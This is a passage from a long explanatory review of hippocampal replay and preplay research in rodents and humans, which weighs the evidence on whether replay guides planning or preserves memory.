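When a rat was away from home, sequences ended at the home well more often than at any other well. This bias moved when the home well moved. Time spent at the home well couldn't explain it, because the sequences did not favour other parts of the arena where the rats had spent even longer. When the rat was at home, the sequences showed little bias toward the well it had just left, which it had no reason to return to.

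Pfeiffer and Foster also compared the sequences with the rats' own routes. They drew circles of increasing size around the rat and, on each circle, measured the angle between the point where the sequence crossed it and the point where the rat later crossed it, so a perfect match gives an angle of zero. For sequences away from home, the angles clustered around zero for the route the rat was about to take and were more spread out for the route it had just taken. This was also true in the first 19 trials, when the pairs of start and end points were new. The rats showed no tendency to face the home well or their coming route during the sequences, so the sequences weren't just depicting whatever lay in front of the rats.

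When the rat's next trip was not to the home well, the sequences before it matched the route the rat took and represented home less than usual. This is better evidence of a link to the next choice than the bias towards home is, because a tendency to replay well-rewarded places would produce sequences to the home well whatever the rat did next.

Other recordings link replay to the choice that follows. *The content of hippocampal “replay”* describes work by Singer and colleagues in a maze with two options. Once rats were choosing correctly more than 85% of the time, forward replay just before the choice was more likely to follow the correct path than the wrong one. *Episodic-like memory trace in awake replay of hippocampal place cell activity sequences* reports that before correct trials on an alternation task, replay represented the arm the rat was about to visit more than the one it had visited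 last. *Prefrontal–thalamic goal states organize spatially aligned hippocampal maps* reports that hippocampal sequences in the three seconds before an animal set off differed depending on its destination.

These studies show that replay and choice are related, but the reason is unclear. Replay might guide the choice, another part of the brain might make the choice and also influence replay, or both might depend on which places have recently provided food.

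### An eight-arm maze that separates past rewards from the next choice

Gillespie, Astudillo Maya and colleagues argue in *Hippocampal replay reflects specific past experiences rather than a plan* (2021) that most earlier tasks couldn't distinguish between these explanations because rats kept going back to a few fixed reward sites. They designed a maze in which the place that had given the most reward was often not the place the rat should visit next.

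Each trial began at a home port. One of two central ports then lit up, and the rat had to hold its nose there for 2 to 20 seconds before choosing any of eight arms. Only one arm, the goal, gave a large reward. After 4 to 15 rewarded visits, the goal moved to another arm without any signal. The rat found out only when it visited the old goal and got nothing, and it then had to search for the new one. The long wait before each choice left plenty of time for planning.

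Suppose arm 3 has rewarded a rat ten times and then stops, so the rat finds it empty and starts searching. A planner would now gain little from simulating a trip to arm 3, except a reminder to go elsewhere. But if replay preserves memories of places that have mattered, it should continue to include arm 3.

In the four rats, between 35% and 47% of ripples contained replay of a part of the maze where the rat was not. A rat was neither more nor less likely to choose an arm next after replaying it. The rats more often replayed arms that had reliably delivered food, even after those arms stopped doing so, and arms they had not visited recently.

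The planning hypothesis is hard to test because replaying a place could make an animal either more or less likely to go there. Gillespie and colleagues point to earlier work in which rats replayed a place where they had received a shock and then avoided it. Gillespie's team also considered that replay might remind a rat to look elsewhere. Either effect should make rats less likely to visit a maze arm after replaying it, but they were no less likely to do so.

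A planner might also replay all eight arms and choose the best. Replay of any one arm would then predict little about the choice, because the rat would also replay the arms it rejected. This could hide some effects of planning, although trials with replay of the goal arm should still differ from trials without it. A more serious problem is that the rats may not have needed to plan. Once a rat has found the goal, it can do well by returning to the arm where it was last rewarded and leaving when it finds that arm empty, which requires only a stored value that changes quickly. Pfeiffer and Foster's rats had to head for home from a new place each time, so a single remembered action would not have got them there.

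The two teams also counted different events. Only 25% to 44% of the bursts Pfeiffer and Foster examined were long and smooth enough to meet their criteria. About 95% of the ripples in Gillespie and colleagues' data contained a continuous representation of space. They attribute this high share to a decoding method that accepts events earlier methods would have excluded. If only long sequences help rats plan, including many other events could make the effect hard to detect.

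Still, the evidence that replay guides the next choice looks weaker across a wider range of tasks. In *Enhanced Reactivation of Remapping Place Cells during Aversive Learning*, four rats chose between a safe arm and an arm where they received shocks. Most replay occurred at the main reward site between trials, and it favoured neither arm. The review *Awake replay* (2025) found "only marginal evidence" that replay in waking rodents supports decisions as they happen. Loren Frank, the senior researcher on the eight-arm experiment, told Lyon (2021) that his team saw no effect of replay on behaviour from one trial to the next. He did not rule out a role in planning, because replay might help update a map of important places that the rat uses later.

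A stationary rat may also look ahead through theta sequences. *Mental exploration of future choices during immobility theta oscillations* reports that these sequences mostly represented distant places, especially the next choice in a memory task. Replay during ripples was rarer in those recordings and was biased towards places the animals visited often. If this is typical, rats could do some of their planning during pauses without replay.

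### What changes during a pause

In *The time course and organization of hippocampal replay*, Mallory, Widloski and Foster (2025) found that for the first three seconds after rats stopped, their replay avoided the path they had just taken. Later in the pause, they mostly replayed past experience. Successive replays also avoided repeating each other, but over a shorter period.

The researchers reproduced this avoidance in a model based on *neuronal fatigue*, which resembles the adaptation that may make theta sweeps alternate. Running along a path tires the cells for that path, so replay is more likely to go somewhere else. Later in the pause, replay of the past depended on input from the cortex to the hippocampus. An earlier version of the work, *Self-avoidance dominates the selection of hippocampal replay*, reports that the rat's future path predominated soon after it stopped.

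Fatigue could make replay look like planning when it isn't. Suppose a rat running east along a corridor stops halfway. Fatigue steers replay away from the western half, which the rat has just crossed, so the replay goes east. This matches the rat's next move only if the rat continues east instead of turning round.

This explanation works less well in an open arena. Suppose fatigue rules out all directions within 45 degrees of the path by which the rat arrived, and replay picks at random from the rest. If the direction of home is not ruled out, the chance that a sequence sets off within 15 degrees of it rises from 30/360, or 8%, to 30/270, or 11%. Fatigue alone therefore can't account for the strong bias towards home that Pfeiffer and Foster found. It might help explain their finding that sequences starting at home tended to point away from the route the rat had just taken.

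Timing could also explain some of the disagreement between experiments, because researchers who sample different parts of a pause will record different mixtures of past and future paths. *Task Demands Predict a Dynamic Switch* reports that replay in rats on a track was mostly about their current position and heading for 10 to 15 seconds before and after they moved. During longer stops, it ranged over the whole track and was equally likely to run forwards or in reverse. Task-focused replay predicted the accuracy of the next decision. This doesn't show that the replay helped, because a more attentive rat might have better-focused replay and also make better decisions.

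### Silencing the hippocampus

In *Execution of new trajectories toward a stable goal without a functional hippocampus* (2023), Duszkiewicz, Rossato and their colleagues tested whether rats need the hippocampus for the task Pfeiffer and Foster had used. They trained 28 rats for eight sessions in a slightly smaller arena, 1.6 metres square. They then injected muscimol, which stops neurons from firing, into the hippocampus before one session and an inactive fluid before another. In separate, anaesthetised rats, the same dose had cut evoked firing by 99% in the dorsal hippocampus and by 85% in the intermediate part further down.

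The rats still learned to run home. Their routes were longer than usual on trials 2 to 4, when the home well was still new. From trial 5 to trial 10, the last trial analyzed, the team found no significant difference in route length. Muscimol also had no clear effect on the random searches. In 25 rats, some from the same group, injections into the medial prefrontal cortex had no detectable effect on trips in either direction.

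To check that muscimol worked, the researchers gave it to 15 of the rats in a pool of water with a hidden platform. The platform moved each day, and the rats had four trials to learn its new position. Rats given the inactive fluid reached the platform much faster after the first trial, but rats given muscimol did not improve. On the first trial of each day, untreated rats also spent about 8% of their time around the platform's old position, twice the chance level. Muscimol eliminated this overnight memory. The dose that severely impaired memory in the pool had a small, temporary effect on the other spatial memory task.

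Duszkiewicz and colleagues think that the rats in the arena were using *path integration*, keeping a running total of their own movements. A rat that leaves home and ends up 60 cm to the east and 80 cm to the north can return in a straight line, 100 cm to the southwest, without knowing where home is in the room. This explanation also weakens Pfeiffer and Foster's argument from new pairs of start and end points, because path integration gives the right direction home from a new place as easily as from a familiar one. On this account, another brain system works out the route and passes it to the hippocampus, where it appears as replay.

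That would explain sequences towards home, but it is less clear how it would explain the ones that matched trips to other wells, since a running total gives only the way back.

A drug experiment can show that rats manage without the hippocampus, but they may still rely on it when it works. Muscimol also stops the hippocampus's other functions along with replay, and the team didn't record from the rats while they ran. Duszkiewicz and colleagues suggest a more specific test, which is to block ripples at the start of each trip home. They predict that this would make no difference in the open arena, but think barriers could change the result because a rat can't then take the straight line that path integration provides. *A recurrent network model of planning explains hippocampal replay and human behavior*, which treats replay as simulated action sequences, describes Widloski and Foster's version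 of the arena as having nine possible reward sites and six walls. A muscimol experiment there would be a fairer test of whether rats need replay to find a route.

In 2012, Jadhav and colleagues detected ripples in awake rats and disrupted them with electrical stimulation. The rats' task required them to remember something from a single trial as well as a rule that stayed the same over many trials. According to Duszkiewicz and colleagues, the disruption impaired only the single-trial memory. Fernández-Ruiz and colleagues later lengthened ripples and found that this kind of memory improved.

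These experiments are the best evidence that awake ripples affect behaviour within a session, but they don't show that ripples help animals plan. Suppose a rat has to visit whichever arm it did not visit last time. If the experimenter disrupts its ripples, the rat may fail to store which arm it just visited, to recall that arm when it chooses, or to simulate the two options. All three failures would lead to the same mistakes. To tell them apart, researchers would need to disrupt only replay of certain routes, or only ripples at certain moments.

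The muscimol results fit this pattern better than they first appear to. The drug impaired rats when they had to learn the location of a new home well in the arena or a new platform position in the pool. Jadhav and colleagues also found an impairment when rats had to use a recent memory. Rats may need the hippocampus to take in a new goal quickly but not to run to it afterwards.

### Future paths before a choice and neglected paths after it

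Wimmer, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Distinct replay signatures for prospective decision-making and memory preservation*, looked for both uses of replay in the same people. The 24 participants made choices in two imaginary worlds. In each world, each of two paths of three pictures led to a reward of 0 to 9 points that drifted over time. A trial could begin with either of two pairs of shapes, and both pairs offered the same two paths.

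For example, someone might choose a diamond and receive 9 points at the end of the path. The next trial in that world might begin with the other pair, in which a pentagon leads to the same path. A person who relied on a stored value for each shape would have learned nothing about the pentagon, but a person who knew where the shapes led would choose it. The participants did this well, as the points they had last received affected their next choice about as much when the shapes had changed as when they had stayed the same.

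Wimmer and colleagues used magnetoencephalography, which measures the weak magnetic fields that brain activity produces outside the head. They trained a computer program to recognise the activity that each picture evoked, then looked for these patterns in the order of a path. Before a choice, forward sequences appeared with about 70 milliseconds between pictures. They were stronger when the starting shapes had changed, which made knowledge of the paths more useful, but only for paths in the current world. After participants saw their reward, replay was stronger for paths they had recently visited less often.

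The team combined the two paths available on each trial, so the increase in replay before a choice was measured across both options together. This fits planning well, but people also took slightly longer to respond when the shapes had changed. They may have had to work harder to recall where the new shapes led, and the extra replay could reflect that effort rather than a comparison of rewards. The method also does not identify individual neurons, so these sequences may not be the same as replay in a rat's place cells. *Human Replay Spontaneously Reorganizes Experience* (Liu, Dolan and colleagues, 2019) did report similarities, including faster playback and a switch of direction after a reward.

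The replay of neglected paths after feedback resembles what Gillespie and colleagues found in rats, though their rats also replayed neglected arms before choosing. When an animal or a person keeps learning about one place, they may overwrite what they know about another, and replaying the neglected place could protect the older memory. Wimmer and colleagues' results suggest that replay can serve planning at one moment and memory a few seconds later.

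### Why some experiences come up more often than others

The disagreement over what replay is for is also a disagreement over how the brain selects what to replay. In 2018, Marcelo Mattar and Nathaniel Daw proposed a rule based on usefulness. Antonov and Dayan (2025), in *Exploring replay*, explain that the rule treats each replayed step as an update to the stored value of an action. The best step to replay is the one that would most improve the animal's future reward, and this improvement is the product of two quantities:

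value of replaying a step = gain × need

*Gain* is how much better the animal would choose at that place after the update. *Need* is how often the animal expects to be there in the future, with later visits counting for less. Replaying a step with a gain of 0.1 and a need of 0.9 is worth 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. Replaying a step with a gain of 1.0 and a need of 0.2 is worth 0.20, so the animal should replay that step first, even though it expects to be there less often.

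The rule can produce replay in both directions. In the corridor with food just past C, updating A or B at first changes nothing, because each would copy a value of 0, so only updating C produces a gain. Once C has a value, updating B produces a gain, and then updating A does, so replay runs in reverse. But need is highest for places the animal is about to pass through, which favours forward replay along its route.

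The rule also explains why a rat may replay a place without then visiting it. Just after its meal, the rat in the two-arm maze still had stored values of 4 for food on the left and 3 for water on the right, although food was now worth only 1. Suppose a single replay of the left arm, using the food's present worth, lowers its stored value to 1. The rat then goes right and gets 3 instead of 1, a gain of 2. Replaying the right arm would change nothing, so its gain is 0. The rat should therefore replay the left arm and then go right. An experimenter who expected replay to match the next choice would count this as evidence against planning.

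In this scheme, the rat does most of the computation while it rests and only looks up stored values at the fork. By a strict definition that isn't planning, because the rat doesn't compare predicted outcomes when it chooses. But if it has had time to replay the right routes, it behaves like a planner and avoids four wasted trips. The effect of a replay could also appear much later than the next trial, which would make it hard to detect with Gillespie and colleagues' method.

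Zhou and colleagues object that an animal can't know how useful a replay will be before performing it. In the two-arm maze, for example, the rat would have to know already that the left arm is worth only 1 to calculate that replaying it has a gain of 2, but the purpose of the replay was to find out what the arm is worth. This is a good objection to the rule as a description of what neurons do, but it leaves open whether a simpler mechanism could approximate the rule. Zhou and colleagues also argue that the rule wrongly predicts that replay will always favour the animal's present goal.

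Antonov and Dayan note that the original rule is also limited because it assumes that the animal knows its environment perfectly, and they extend it to animals that are uncertain. Suppose one option gives a point 51% of the time. The other has an unknown chance of giving a point, with every chance from 0 to 100% equally likely, so it gives a point 50% of the time on average. An animal with two turns can expect 1.02 points from choosing the known option twice. If it tries the unknown option first, it expects 0.50 points on that turn. After a success, its estimate for that option rises to 67%, so it should choose it again. After a failure, it should switch to the known option. This gives an expected total of about 1.09 points, so the animal should try the unknown option first even though its average chance is slightly lower.

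This gives a planner a reason to replay places it has not visited recently, since the food may have moved there. That could explain part of what Gillespie and colleagues saw. But if it did, replay of a neglected arm should have made a visit to that arm more likely, and they found no such effect.

Zhou and colleagues propose that replay follows from the way memory works. In their computer model, each experience becomes linked to a *context*, a fading mixture of what has happened recently, so experiences that occur close together in time have similar contexts. The links form faster for new or rewarding experiences. During rest, one memory becomes active and brings back its context, which tends to activate a memory from just before or just after it. That memory then brings back its own context, and the process repeats until the chain stops. The model doesn't use the same memory twice in a chain.

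Each part of this process reproduces something researchers have seen. When the model is "awake", its surroundings serve as a cue, so replay usually starts where the animal is. Rewarded places are replayed more often because their links formed faster. Contexts connect a memory to what came before and after it, so replay can run in either direction. Memories from different trips can also join into a path the animal has never taken. As the model practises a task, it becomes less likely to start a replay with that task's memories, so neglected memories have more chance to start one.

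The model does all this without calculating which replay would be most useful. But it needed a special mechanism to suppress well-practised memories, and Zhou and colleagues say that biologists have yet to establish how the brain might do this. They aimed to match the general patterns in the data, not the exact numbers. Matching patterns after the fact is easier than predicting them, and the same caution applies to Mattar and Daw's rule.

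*A model of hippocampal replay driven by experience and environmental structure* (Diekmann and Cheng, 2023) also describes a way to choose what to replay without calculating future benefit. In the model, the next experience to be replayed depends on how strong it is, how similar it is to the previous one, and whether it has already been replayed. This replay still helps a simulated animal learn to navigate, so replay can be useful even if the brain doesn't select experiences for their usefulness.

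In *The role of experience in prioritizing hippocampal replay* (Huelin Gorriz, Takigawa and Bendor, 2023), rats ran on two tracks that differed in familiarity or in the number of laps. The total amount of waking replay for a track predicted how much the rat later replayed that track in its sleep. *Awake replay* proposes that waking replay marks memories for the sleeping brain to strengthen and also trains the animal for later trips. The recordings alone can't show that the marking causes the later replay, because an experience that is easy to replay might be replayed often in both waking and sleep.

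*The hippocampus as a generative model* (Nalluru, Glitz and colleagues, 2026) suggests that a single process could support both planning and learning. A system that has learned how its surroundings work can generate examples of what might happen, then use them to anticipate the future or to train other circuits while no new information is coming in. On this view, the main question about a particular replay is which circuits receive it and what they do with it.

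### If memory came first

If replay first evolved to maintain memories, it would have helped animals that couldn't plan, while also giving them much of what planning requires. Gillespie and colleagues list earlier findings that rats replay shortcuts they have never used between places they know. A memory system can produce new routes like these by joining pieces of different journeys, but not by only playing back old ones. Zhou and colleagues' model shows how this joining could arise as a side effect of linking memories through shared context, without selection for planning.

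Recordings of rats can't show that replay served memory before it guided choice, because what replay does today may differ from what it originally did. Memory for routes is useful mainly because it helps an animal choose where to go, so selection may have favoured replay for both functions from the start.

The memory account changes where to look for the new connection that the assembly claim requires. Reward already affects what rats replay, and in Zhou and colleagues' model it does so by strengthening memories as they form. If replay began this way, reward signals may have reached the hippocampus long before any animal planned, because they marked which experiences were worth keeping. A planner also needs a connection from the hippocampus back to circuits that can assign a place its current value. When replay follows a route to a place, the activity has to reach those circuits early enough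 to affect the choice.

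## Preplay, and how hippocampal sequences arise in young animals

*Preplay of future place cell sequences by hippocampal cellular assemblies* (Dragoi and Tonegawa, 2010) reported that before mice had entered a track, some groups of hippocampal neurons fired during rest in orders that matched how the same cells later fired along it. If replay comes only from memory, place cells shouldn't fire in the order of a path until the animal has travelled the path, or at least its pieces. If this preplay is real, an animal has some of the machinery for representing paths before it has any paths to remember. Other researchers have looked for preplay and found none, and much of the disagreement is about how to tell a real match from one that arose by chance.

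### Recording before a first run

The mice ran back and forth along a familiar straight track with a chocolate sprinkle at each end. A barrier separated one end from a new arm. While the mice rested at the ends of the track, Dragoi and Tonegawa recorded from CA1, the part of the hippocampus that receives the output of CA3. They then removed the barrier and let the mice explore. They used the order in which cells fired along the new arm as a *template* and compared it with every earlier burst that included at least four of the same cells.

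In the three mice with enough active cells, 75 of the bursts compared (14.2%) matched the template forwards or backwards. Most of these weren't just replay of the familiar track, since 72% had no significant match with its order. A smaller comparison used cells that had been silent while the mice ran on the familiar track. Of 24 sets of three such cells, 16 matched perfectly, compared with about 8 expected by chance, since two of the six possible orders of three cells are perfect matches.

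The mice might have treated the new arm as an extension of the old track. But the researchers had also recorded four mice, including these three, before the animals had ever been on a straight track. The mice slept in a high-walled box from which they couldn't see the track, and 16.1% of the bursts matched the order in which cells later fired on the first run. Dragoi and Tonegawa (2013) reported that distinct sets of sequences in rats matched several new tracks. According to RIKEN, a Japanese research institute, they estimated that the place cells could encode at least 15 future experiences.

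### What counts as a match

Dragoi and Tonegawa scored each burst with a *rank-order correlation*, which is 1 if the cells fire in the same order as the template and −1 if they fire in the opposite order. Suppose five cells fire in the order A, B, C, D, E along a track and A, C, B, D, E in a burst. The correlation is 0.9, but 5 of the 120 possible orders score at least that high, so a randomly ordered burst would do so 4.2% of the time.

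The researchers shuffled the order of the cells in the template 200 times and counted a burst as a match only if it fit the original template better than it fit 97.5% of the shuffled versions. The example above would fail this test. Place cells can fire in different places when an animal runs the other way, so the researchers compared each burst with two templates, one for each direction. A burst had a 2.5% chance of matching each template by luck, so 1,000 random bursts would produce about 50 matches, about 25 for each template.

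The true figure can be lower when few cells take part. Four cells can fire in only 24 orders, so even a perfect match occurs in 4.2% of shuffles and can't pass the threshold. Dragoi and Tonegawa put the chance level for the new arm at 3.2%. Either way, 14.2% is far more than chance should produce if the bursts resemble the shuffled versions.

The bursts may not be independent. Some cells may be more excitable than others and nearly always fire early in a burst, so that one mouse's bursts all follow much the same order. That order has about a 5% chance of matching a new track. Over many tracks, an average of 50 in 1,000 bursts would still match, but on any one track, either nearly all of them or almost none would.

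Dragoi and Tonegawa's test of the overall percentage treated every burst as an independent trial, which is how they could report a probability below 10⁻³² for the matches to the new arm. If the bursts share an order, the number of animals and tracks matters much more than the number of bursts. All four mice showed preplay of their first track, which makes it less likely that a shared order matched the track by luck, but four is a small sample. The experiment in rats also counts against a lucky match, because one fixed order couldn't match several tracks that each had a different order.

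### A failure to find preplay

In 2015, Silva, Feng and Foster reported recordings of hundreds of place cells in rats that explored several new tracks. Many bursts occurred before the rats' first run, but the order in which cells fired in them had no detectable relation to their order on the tracks. After the run, bursts did trace paths along the tracks, unless a drug had blocked *NMDA receptors* during the run. Neurons often use these receptors to strengthen their connections, so the result suggests that the sequences came from learning.

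Dragoi and Tonegawa had suggested that earlier researchers missed preplay because they used insensitive methods or recorded too little data. That is a poor explanation for why Silva and colleagues didn't find it, since they had far more cells than the 10 to 26 per mouse in the sleep-box recordings. When they cut their data down to 15 cells, the typical correlation strength before the run was 0.35, compared with 0.36 for shuffled data.

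The two groups disagree less about learning than about what comes before it. *Development of schemas revealed by prior experience and NMDA receptor knock-out* (Dragoi and Tonegawa, 2013) compared normal mice with mice that lacked working NMDA receptors in CA3. Place cells in both kinds of mice were imprecise on their first track. By the second session, the stretch of track where a typical cell fired had shrunk by 8 cm in normal mice and by less than 1 cm in the mutants, which did not catch up until the next day. So even on Dragoi and Tonegawa's account, experience has to refine the sequences, though they think it builds on a framework already active during earlier sleep.

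### Rigid cells and plastic cells

Grosmark and Buzsáki (2016), in *Diversity in neural firing dynamics supports both rigid and learned hippocampal sequences*, suggest how both groups could be partly right. They recorded from four rats during sleep, then on a new track, then during sleep again. They measured how much each cell contributed to sequences that traced the track. Among the cells that contributed strongly in the first sleep, 73% also did so in the second.

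Grosmark and Buzsáki split the 216 strong contributors in half, calling the cells whose contribution rose least "rigid" and the others "plastic". The dividing line is somewhat arbitrary because the cells formed a continuous range, but cells at the two ends behaved differently. Rigid cells tended to fire often and in less specific places, while plastic cells fired less often and became more specific to one place as the rat explored. Sequences matched the track better in the second sleep than in the first. This improvement disappeared when the researchers left out the 10 to 20% of cells that had changed most, but remained when they left out the 75% that had changed least.

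A few plastic cells thus joined an existing backbone and supplied most of what was specific to the new track. This could explain some of the disagreement about preplay. Fast-firing cells are easier to detect, so a small recording may contain a larger share of rigid cells and show more order before the first run. Randomly choosing 15 cells from a large recording would not reproduce that bias. None of these experiments tested this explanation directly, and it would be weakened if recordings of hundreds of cells showed no preplay among the fastest-firing ones.

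### Looking at food in an arm the rat has never entered

A rat may also form a sequence for a new place because it can see something it wants there. In *Hippocampal place cells construct reward related sequences through unexplored space* (2015), Ólafsdóttir, Barry and colleagues let four rats run on the stem of a T-shaped track while a transparent barrier kept them out of both arms. An experimenter put food in one arm while the rats watched. The rats then rested for at least an hour before the team removed the barrier and recorded the order in which cells fired along each arm.

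| Rest period | Part of the track | Bursts that matched | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the rats saw the track | Stem | 4.12% | 4.08% |
| Before the rats saw the track | Arm that later held food | 4.74% | 4.56% |
| After the rats saw the food | Arm that had held food | 7.37% | 4.86% |
| After the rats saw the food | Other arm | 4.41% | 4.22% |

Matches clearly exceeded chance only for the baited arm, and only after the rats had seen the food. The effect was small, with 120 matches in 1,628 bursts compared with about 79 expected by chance. The rats also stood nearer to the baited arm and looked at it more while the food was there, and cells that would later fire in that arm were already more active than cells for the other arm. Ólafsdóttir and colleagues found that this extra activity alone did not explain the matching order.

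These sequences fit the definition of preplay, but they may have a different origin from those in Dragoi and Tonegawa's sleeping mice. The rats could see where the arm was and how far it extended, so they had information they could use to build a path to the food, whereas the mice in the box had seen nothing of the track. The low numbers from the first rest period are a second failure to find the kind of preplay that Dragoi and Tonegawa described.

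A hippocampal sequence towards visible food is closer to planning, because it represents a place the animal has never been and might want to go. It might also be a trace of having stared at the arm with the food. When the barrier was removed, all four rats turned first towards that arm, but a rat that only remembered seeing the food there would do the same.

### How preplay could arise without a map

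In *Intrinsic dynamics of randomly clustered networks generate place fields and preplay*, Breffle, Germaine and colleagues (2024) use a computer model to show that preplay does not require the hippocampus to contain maps of places the animal has yet to visit. They assign model neurons at random to overlapping clusters and connect excitatory neurons to each other only if they share a cluster. The main version has 15 clusters. Most neurons belong to just one, and the few that belong to more link the clusters together.

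As the simulated animal runs along a track, every neuron receives the same cues, which grow or fade steadily with distance. The strength of each cue varies from neuron to neuron but is similar within a cluster. During simulated sleep, the location cues are off. Random firing sometimes sets off a burst, which spreads from cluster to cluster.

If one cluster happens to respond most strongly near the start of a new track and another near the end, neurons that belong to both respond to a mixture of the cues and fire most in the middle. During sleep, a burst that begins in the first cluster spreads through these shared neurons to the second, so the order of firing matches the start, middle and end of the track. On another track, the first cluster might respond most strongly near the end and the second near the start. The same burst would then match that track in reverse.

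The connections don't change during the simulation, so the match can't come from learning. It appears because the clusters influence both the spread of a burst and the places where neurons fire. The best preplay came from networks with distinct clusters and enough overlap for activity to pass between them in a few steps. With too little overlap, a burst would tend to die out where it began, and with too much, the neurons would fire together in no clear order.

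For 14% or 16% of bursts to match a new track, the wiring that orders the bursts also has to affect where the cells fire on the track, as it does in the model. Having many sequences would not be enough. If an animal had 15 unrelated sequences, each with a 5% chance of matching a new track, the chance that at least one matched would be 1 − 0.95¹⁵, or 54%. With 45 sequences it would be 90%. But if the animal produced them all equally often, only 5% of bursts would match on average.

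Breffle and colleagues found that the model's place cells had broadly similar properties to those recorded in rats on their first visit to a W-shaped track. This makes their explanation plausible but doesn't show that the hippocampus is wired this way. They also point out that a library of stored maps fits other evidence badly, because researchers who tested rats in 11 environments found no sign that the hippocampus reused a map.

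### Rats raised in spheres

The mice in the sleep box had never been on a track, but they had lived in cages with straight walls and flat floors, where they may have learned about straight paths, much as Tolman's rats learned a maze without a reward. Farooq and Dragoi (2024), in *Experience of Euclidean geometry sculpts the development and dynamics*, tested this by raising rats from birth in translucent spheres 58 cm across, with their mothers and littermates. At 24 days old, five of these rats slept in a small rounded box and then ran on a straight track for the first time. The researchers compared them with five rats of about the same age from ordinary cages.

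Both groups showed preplay of the track, but the rats from spheres showed less of it, and their cells' firing was less specific to one place. Groups of cells that represented opposite ends of the track were also more alike in these rats, perhaps because a sphere has no ends or corners to tell apart. Yet the researchers could decode a rat's position equally well in both groups, with a typical error of just over 5 cm. Four days of experience on several straight tracks removed most of the differences.

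Rats can have preplay of a straight track without experience of straight walls or flat floors, though such experience increases it. This doesn't show that the sequences are innate, because a rat walking around the inside of a sphere still passes through one place after another and could learn from that how places follow each other. To rule this out, an experimenter would have to stop young rats from moving about at all, which would disrupt much more than their sense of space. The result also comes from one of the scientists who first reported preplay, so a test by a laboratory that had failed to find it would be more convincing.

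### The order in which sequences appear

Farooq and Dragoi also summarise earlier recordings from young rats raised in ordinary cages. Different kinds of hippocampal activity appeared at different ages:

| Age | What the recordings showed |
|---|---|
| 15 days | Activity during sleep matches single places on a track the rat has yet to visit |
| 15 to 22 days | Place cells gradually become more stable |
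| 17 days | Sequences during sleep match a future path |
| 23 to 24 days | Theta sequences appear, and sleep after a run matches the run better than sleep before it |

If this order is right, preplay begins about a week before theta sequences, so theta sequences can't be the original source of ordered firing in the hippocampus, although they may still help it learn a particular path. The last row also distinguishes preplay from replay that reflects memory. A 17-day-old rat's sleeping brain can produce a sequence that matches a track, but the match does not yet improve after the rat runs there.

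We can infer little about evolution from these ages, since a part can form early in each animal and still be a recent addition to the species. It would be more useful to know whether 17-day-old rats can plan. If they can't, ordered sequences are not sufficient for planning, and something that matures later must use them.

### A stock of sequences

Preplay would be of no use to a mouse in deciding where to go, even though the word suggests that the brain predicts a place before seeing it. Dragoi and Tonegawa wrote that their results fit a predictive role for the hippocampus, but they could identify the matching bursts only after the mice had run on the track. Before that, nothing distinguished the 16.1% of bursts that would match from the roughly five times as many that wouldn't, so the mice couldn't have told which to follow. The mice also had no information about the track to put into the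 bursts.

*Internal operations in the hippocampus* (Dragoi, 2013) gives a better description, in which the hippocampus already produces many short sequences, and a new experience selects some of them and attaches them to places. Dragoi cites an experiment in which he and his colleagues artificially strengthened connections within the hippocampus. Some of the old place-cell sequences on a familiar, unchanged track then disappeared, and new ones replaced them. This shows that internal wiring helps determine which cells fire where, but not that the wiring has a useful order before an animal has learned anything.

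Ready-made sequences could make learning faster. *The content of hippocampal "replay"* notes that reverse replay can occur after a single run along a new track, even though theta sequences are poorly ordered on the first lap. Breffle and colleagues conclude that the necessary connections must already exist. A few seconds of experience might instead strengthen connections enough to produce replay, and there is some evidence for that too.

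A sequence of firing cells can't serve as a planner's world model until the cells are linked to places. Before a rat has run a path, a burst in which cells A, B and C fire in order doesn't represent the fact that a left turn leads to water. Once the rat has run the path, A can stand for the fork, B for the left arm and C for the water, so the same sequence can represent what follows from turning left.

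If Breffle and colleagues are right, selection would have had to supply a way of attaching sequences to places, but not to specify the sequences themselves. Overlapping clusters are common in the brain and form even in hippocampal neurons grown in a dish, so selection need not have shaped them for planning or for maps. The clusters would then be an exaptation, a by-product that was later put to use.

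## How hippocampal predictions reach the circuits that assign value

A sequence of place cells can represent that a left turn leads to water, but to plan, a rat also has to work out what the water is worth to it at that moment. Fibres from the hippocampal formation run to the *ventral striatum*, the lower part of the striatum, where many neurons fire when an animal gets a reward. *Integrating cortico-limbic-basal ganglia architectures for learning model-based and model-free navigation strategies* explains that an animal simulating a route would need such a link to recognise when the imagined route reaches a reward, since no real reward is present. The review proposes that the ventral striatum supplies this information by relating places to the rewards found there.

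### Reward cells that fire at a fork

In 2009, van der Meer and Redish looked for a reward signal at the kind of junction where Johnson and Redish had seen hippocampal sweeps. Five rats ran laps of a maze with four T-shaped turns. At the start of each session, the rats had to find out which side of the last turn led to food. They paused at this turn in the early laps and stopped pausing as they learned.

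Some cells in the ventral striatum responded when the rats got food. In the first ten laps, these cells also fired more at the last turn than cells with no response to food. By laps 61 to 70 this difference had disappeared, although the cells still responded just as strongly to the food. Similarly, in a decoding analysis, the activity of the recorded cells looked more like their activity at the feeders when a rat spent more than 2.5 seconds at the last turn. This also happened just before a rat that had gone the wrong way turned back.

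A cell that fires whenever a rat stands still could produce much of this, because rats stop both to eat and to hesitate. Van der Meer and Redish therefore repeated the analysis using only cells that responded at just one of the two feeders on the rewarded side. Rats stopped at both feeders, so a cell that signalled stillness should have responded at both. These cells still fired more at the last turn. A learned response to the sight of the junction also explains the signal poorly. The stretch between the junction and the food should have predicted reward at least as well, but the signal did not increase there.

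The signal appeared when a planner would need it, but it may not have been specific enough to guide a choice. In the two-arm maze after the meal, a planner needs a value of 1 when it predicts the left arm and 3 when it predicts the right. Over a pause with equal numbers of sweeps to each side, the average is 2, and it would still be 2 if the food and water changed places. Van der Meer and Redish averaged over many pauses and did not record from the hippocampus at the same time. Testing whether the striatum evaluates each option in turn would require recording from both regions at once and comparing striatal firing during sweeps to different arms.

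The signal may not have come from the hippocampus, because the ventral striatum also receives input from the orbitofrontal cortex and the amygdala, a region involved in emotion. Rats with hippocampal damage still seem to press a lever less when the food it delivers loses value, so they can use some predictions about reward without the hippocampus. They might need the hippocampus to evaluate places but not lever presses.

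### Joint replay in the hippocampus and striatum

In *Hippocampus Leads Ventral Striatum in Replay of Place-Reward Information* (2009), Lansink, Goltstein and colleagues recorded from the hippocampus and ventral striatum at once, but studied rest after a run instead of pauses before a choice. Four rats ran in one direction around a triangular track with three wells, one each for sugar solution, vanilla dessert and chocolate mousse. Only one well held a reward on each lap.

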